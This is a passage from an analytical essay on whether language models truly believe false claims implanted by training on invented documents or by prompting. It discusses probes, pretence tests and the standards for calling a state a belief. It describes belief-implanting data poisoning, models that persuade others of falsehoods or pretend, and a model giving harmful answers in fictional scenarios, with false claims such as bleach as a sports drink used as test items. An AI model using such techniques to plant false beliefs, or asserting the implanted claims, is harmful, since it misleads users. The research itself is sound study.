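The researchers tested whether a claim carried over to related questions by giving the model tasks that depended on it indirectly. For the cake claim, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Hotter ovens presumably wear out sooner, so the claim should affect the estimate. Both prompted and trained models usually gave answers that fitted the false claims, although the obvious falsehoods had less effect on practical tasks. A false claim about gravity changed one model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Direct editing mostly failed, often getting across one consequence of a claim but not the others.

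The results for recent events are weaker evidence about the training than they seem. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events and trained the model to accept that they never happened, a claim the original model already treated as plausible. Their scores also leave out ambiguous answers and refusals. On direct questions about these events, the original model declined to answer half the time and the trained model a fifth of the time.

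The researchers then challenged the models in three ways. They told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another language model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up, while trained models mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. With six claims implanted in the model Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning didn't reliably reduce acceptance, and the model changed its position partway through in at most 10 per cent of cases. In one example from Slocum and colleagues, it still recommended 450°F after nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

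The training failed mainly on obvious falsehoods. The model trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when the researchers asked the model to criticise a text that stated the law. How plausible a claim was to the original model predicted well whether the training would work, and accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most of the tests.

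However, maintaining a claim when challenged isn't always a sign of belief. The opponent in the debates was right, and a reasonable believer might have changed their mind. The models had been trained on 40,000 documents supporting the false fact, which gave them some reason not to defer to a single critic. But a test that gives its highest score to a model that no argument can persuade partly measures stubbornness. Comparing how the models respond to a plain "Are you sure?" and to a good argument would be more informative, because only the argument should affect their answers.

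### Accepting a claim and pretending to

The blog post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM* describes a simple way to pass many tests of belief without believing anything. When told to pretend that honey spoils quickly and to answer all questions accordingly, Llama 3.3 70B scored 100 per cent on all four of the post's tests, which included multiple-choice and open questions. It did better than a version with the claim trained into it. The prompted model still scored almost 100 per cent when the prompt also included a challenge, such as a warning about false training.

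Slocum and colleagues got a different result. Their pretending model did well on ordinary questions but poorly when they told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. Their wording may explain the difference, because they asked what the model "actually" believed, which amounts to telling it to stop pretending. In either case, a model that answers as if a claim were true may only be following an instruction.

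A better test might put the false claim in conflict with another of the model's goals. The blog post reports an attempt using the claim that bleach is an effective sports drink. A model that believed this and wanted to keep people safe should tell a thirsty athlete with no Gatorade to drink bleach, while a model that was only pretending might stop once someone could get hurt. No version of the model recommended bleach often, and the pretending one did so most, at 20 per cent. A reader replied that the training had probably failed, since that model also did badly on easier questions about bleach. The reader suggested using a claim that is harmless by itself, such as that uranium is lighter than air, and then asking about jumping off a building on a uranium surfboard. This test would still work only if the model cared about safety in every context, and the post's author found another model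 that produced harmful answers in scenarios it had recognised as fictional.

Slocum and colleagues also trained a model on conversations in which it was told to pretend that a false claim was true. When they removed the instructions, the model no longer acted on the claim. So training can apparently teach a model to answer as if a claim were true without making it accept the claim. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed only whatever the model uses for role play. Their explanation is a guess, but the result is good evidence that the models trained on documents were doing something other than pretending.

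Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to combine the two methods. They trained the small model Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, with each claim in a marked place in the prompt before its document. They then put a new false claim there and counted how often the model acted on it without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, the rate was 9 per cent for the original model, 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and 86 per cent after training on 10,000, though the new claims came from the same generator as the training claims. Models trained this way still abandoned false claims under pressure more often than models trained on a single claim.

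The original model often answered in line with the claim too, but it nearly always cited the claim's source. Sutradhar and Roger counted that as a failure because they wanted the model to treat the claim like its own knowledge. That criterion suits their purpose but is a poor test of belief in general, because someone who says "according to the timetable, the train leaves at six" usually believes that it does.

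In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for using the claim without naming its source, even in its reasoning. Its scores rose on most tests, but the researchers warn that training a model to do well on a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust. They therefore also used a technique that estimates which words the activity in the model's middle layers points towards. When the original model processed answers that accepted a false claim, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up far more than usual. In the trained model, they came up no more than they did for true claims. This counts against the suspicion that the model was internally rejecting what it said, though a network might register that something is false without its activity pointing towards such words.

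### What a truth probe reads

Researchers more often look for beliefs with a truth probe, which predicts from a network's activity whether a sentence is true. To train one, they run the model on many sentences, record the activity at one layer as a list of numbers, and label each record "true" or "false". The probe receives only these records, not the sentences, and learns a weight for each number. It then multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results, and outputs "true" if the total is positive or "false" if it is negative.

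Suppose each record has only two numbers:

| Sentence | True? | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain | No | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | Yes | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | No | −1 | 1 |

The first number tracks whether the sentence is true, and the second tracks whether it mentions a city together with the right country. If the researchers train the probe only on sentences without "not", the two numbers always agree, so the training data give no basis for weighting one above the other. If the probe gives each a weight of 1, "Paris is in France" scores 1 + 1 = 2 and "Paris is in Spain" scores −2, so the probe appears to detect truth perfectly. But "Paris is not in France" and "Paris is not in Spain" both score 0. If the second number had varied more widely than the first, the probe would have given it more weight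 and got those two sentences backwards.

Friedman and Duede (2026) describe a real case of this kind in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a truth probe on positive statements, and Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that it failed on negated ones. Later researchers solved much of this problem. One group found two patterns in models' activity, one that follows truth in general and another that also depends on whether the sentence is negative.

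Even a probe trained on negative sentences may track something other than truth. Friedman and Duede point out that it might track whether experts widely believe a sentence, since most true sentences in a set of general knowledge are also ones that experts accept. Invented documents used to implant a false claim often describe experts who endorse it. One training conversation written for this purpose by Slocum and colleagues says that professional bakers universally recognise 450°F as correct. A probe that tracked expert opinion would therefore label the cake claim "true" whether or not the model believed it. Researchers could test this by writing documents in which every expert recommends 350°F but every cake baked at that temperature comes out raw.

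Slocum and colleagues trained their probes on 200 general-knowledge questions, then applied them to the implanted claims. They counted a success only if the probe labelled the false claim "true" and the real fact "false". Both prompted and trained models usually passed, except on the obvious falsehoods. This result is hard to interpret because the prompted models often abandoned their claims when challenged. Perhaps the probe detects what the current text presents as true, or perhaps a prompt changes what a model believes until someone argues with it.

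The researchers then tried a stricter test on a smaller model. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and collected 20 more facts that they didn't implant. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every topic. If a single pattern distinguished implanted falsehoods from truths, the probe should find it. The probe identified most of the false claims, but it missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about events before then.

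If a probe can distinguish the implanted claims from true ones, it doesn't follow that the model disbelieves them. Slocum and colleagues found that one of these probes relied partly on signs of hypothetical situations and partly on how normal a statement seemed. The invented documents used words such as "surprising" more than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have been detecting their style. The claims that escaped detection are also the ones the model had least reason to doubt, and it had no contrary information about the latest events.

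### Four standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards that a state inside a language model should meet before we count it as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

The accuracy standard applies to a whole class of states, so it does not by itself rule out an implanted false belief. If a pattern of activity marks what a model believes, it should usually occur with true sentences on subjects the model knows about. It can still mark a false sentence when the model has had misleading training, just as someone who learned to bake from a misprinted cookbook has a false belief and many true ones. The ordinary truth probe gives fairly good evidence of such a pattern for the more plausible claims.

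A model's beliefs should also fit together. The cake claim meets this standard quite well, since it affects recipes, safety rules and budgets, and the probe usually labels the correct temperature "false". The false law of gravity is much harder to fit with other facts. Under an inverse cube law, the year of a planet in a circular orbit would be proportional to the square of its distance from the Sun. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year would last 5.2², or about 27 Earth years, but it actually lasts about 12. A model that uses the false law in physics problems and also gives the right length for Jupiter's year has two pieces of information that can't both be true. The obvious falsehoods may have failed partly because they contradict so much of what the model had already learned.

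Training a model to accept a false claim can also damage its unrelated knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including Hogwarts and some names they had made up. The models that had each been trained on one false claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones, while the model that was given its claims in the prompt kept most of this ability. So when a model changes its answers on many subjects after training, some of the changes may result from damage rather than from a new belief.

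Under the uniformity criterion, the same kind of state should mark beliefs on every subject, whether cakes or golf. The stricter probes test this best because each had to judge a topic that wasn't in its training data. Most implanted claims failed because probes trained on other topics classified them as false, but the most plausible claims passed. If the probes were partly detecting the style of the invented documents, however, a failure is weaker evidence about belief.

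The standard of use requires the state to guide what the model does. Training on the documents changed the code the model wrote for an oven, but we don't know whether the activity the probe reads produced that change. Bush and colleagues addressed this problem in the Sokoban agent by altering its activity and watching where it went. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark have shown that altering activity along a truth direction can make a language model treat true statements as false and false statements as true. An experimenter could test the cake claim in the same way, by pushing the activity towards "false" whenever the model processes "450°F" and checking whether the model sets the oven to 350°F.

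By these standards, there is a good case that a plausible implanted claim is belief-like, although more evidence is needed that the model uses it. The inverse cube law fails the standard of coherence and probably that of uniformity, even though the model uses it in calculations.

### Start inside the model or with its behaviour?

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) wants researchers to go beyond finding a single pattern for truth and read a system's propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and desires, from its internal workings. He proposes a "thought logging" system that would take a description of the algorithm an AI system is running, and perhaps facts about its surroundings, and keep an ongoing list of its attitudes. An extended version would also record the reasons or mechanisms behind each attitude. Nobody can do this for people except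 piecemeal, mostly by watching how they behave.

Friedman and Duede think this kind of research has to start from behaviour. They argue that the same inner state may fit several attitudes, and that a probe is too crude to tell them apart. Their main example is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it, which they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Accepting a claim means treating it as good enough to act on. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent while preparing the defence, but not when deciding whether to lend the client money. The lawyer will reason from the claim and avoid contradicting it, much as a believer would. To find out whether the lawyer believes it, we have to see how the lawyer acts when the stakes or the evidence change.

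They also worry that probes detect only the concepts researchers look for. Probes for Othello-GPT's record of the board gave very different results depending on whether researchers labelled the squares as black or white, or as the current player's or the opponent's. Similarly, if a model sorts claims into "true", "true in this story" and "what the user assumes", we won't discover this by training probes for only "true" and "false".

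The two approaches differ on the model that uses the inverse cube law to solve problems but rejects it in a text. A thought log could record that the model took gravity to be inverse cube at one moment and inverse square a minute later. Chalmers is open to including less familiar attitudes, so the log might classify the first state as something short of belief. An extended log might also record why the model's state changed.

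Friedman and Duede would presumably want to see more of the model's behaviour before calling either state a belief. An experimenter could present the same problem as a classroom exercise and as part of planning a real satellite launch. If the model used the inverse cube law only in the exercise, its state would look more like acceptance than belief. The experimenter could also supply measurements of Jupiter's moons that conflict with the law. A model that believed the law should become less confident in it, while one that had merely accepted it might keep using it.

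A probe can't be the starting point, because its labels mark which sentences are true, not which ones the model believes. We need some behaviour to connect the two. But behaviour can mislead too, as it did with the model that pretended that honey spoils, and no list of situations is long enough to rule out every kind of pretence. If the activity of a pretending model differed reliably from that of a model trained on documents, we would have good reason to treat their identical answers differently. So we can use each kind of evidence to correct the other, as doctors can with a brain scan and a conversation when a patient seems not to understand.

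### No belief, a weak belief or several?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), who share Dennett's view of belief, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that language models' beliefs depend on context far more than those of people or animals. When they looked for examples of models lying, they kept finding cases where the model's beliefs might have changed instead.

In one experiment, Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. It was then very hard to get Gemini to say it was anything else, though strong evidence against the claim could do so. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen had a different effect. They also gave the model unlikely roles, such as a secret agent guarding documents under the White House. When they told it that it could stop playing the role, it almost always said that it was Gemini. They conclude that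 some prompts change what a model believes about itself, while others only make it play a role, and that plausible prompts may be more likely to change beliefs.

The first case is weaker evidence of instability than it seems. A model has very little information about which system it is apart from its training and its prompt, and companies do use prompts to provide that information. A person who woke up in hospital with no memory would also reasonably believe a convincing letter about who they were. But the right temperature for baking a cake doesn't depend on the conversation, so it would be much harder to justify a model changing its answer about that without new evidence.

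Smith and colleagues also describe more serious difficulties. We can usually work out what an animal believes from its actions because we know roughly what it wants, such as food or safety. With a language model, we are unsure of both its beliefs and its desires. We can also doubt what people say when their actions contradict it, but a model that only produces text has no other actions to compare with its words. If one reply relies on the inverse cube law and another rejects it, neither is better evidence of what the model really thinks. Smith and colleagues point out that even though researchers implanted the law on purpose, we still have to check whether the training worked, using the same methods we would use for any other belief.

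If a belief had to guide behaviour in every context, the model would have no belief about gravity, and people would lack many of the beliefs we normally attribute to them. Someone may know that the shops close at four on Sundays and still, while writing a shopping list, plan to go at five.

We could instead say that the model weakly believes the law, which could mean several things. A weak belief may be an uncertain one, but someone who is 60 per cent sure that it will rain is unsure both when packing a bag and when talking to a neighbour. The gravity model doesn't seem uncertain in this way, since it uses the law in one context and rejects it in another. A belief may also be weak because it is easy to dislodge, as in the prompted models, or because it affects only a few kinds of task. The "belief rates" in these experiments don't distinguish these kinds of weakness. A rate of 60 per cent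 could come from a model that answers every question inconsistently or from one that always accepts the claim in calculations but never in criticism. Schwitzgebel would call both in-between cases of belief, but we would expect the two models to behave quite differently.

Treating the model as having several local beliefs fits the gravity case better. Friedman and Duede mention philosophers who think human beliefs are fragmented too, so that different situations bring out different ones. Hurley suggested something similar about animals when she described islands of practical rationality. But we could invent a new local belief for every surprising answer, which would be as empty as Bennett's libertine procedure. To avoid this, we have to say in advance where each belief applies. For example, we might predict that the model will use the inverse cube law whenever it has to calculate something,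 even in a new subject such as tides, but never when someone asks whether a text is correct.

Most of the implanted claims don't need this treatment. The plausible ones guided the model's behaviour in many kinds of task and survived most challenges, so it is reasonable to attribute a fairly general belief to the model, at least on an interpretationist view. Whether attributing a belief is justified may therefore vary between claims in the same model.

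People also tend to give up a belief they hold only in some contexts when they notice that it conflicts with another. The person with the shopping list changes the plan once someone points out that the shops close at four. An experimenter could test whether the gravity model does the same by asking it to criticise a text that states the inverse cube law, then giving it a physics problem in the same conversation. If it explained why the law is false and then used it anyway, we would have to doubt that both answers came from a single believer.
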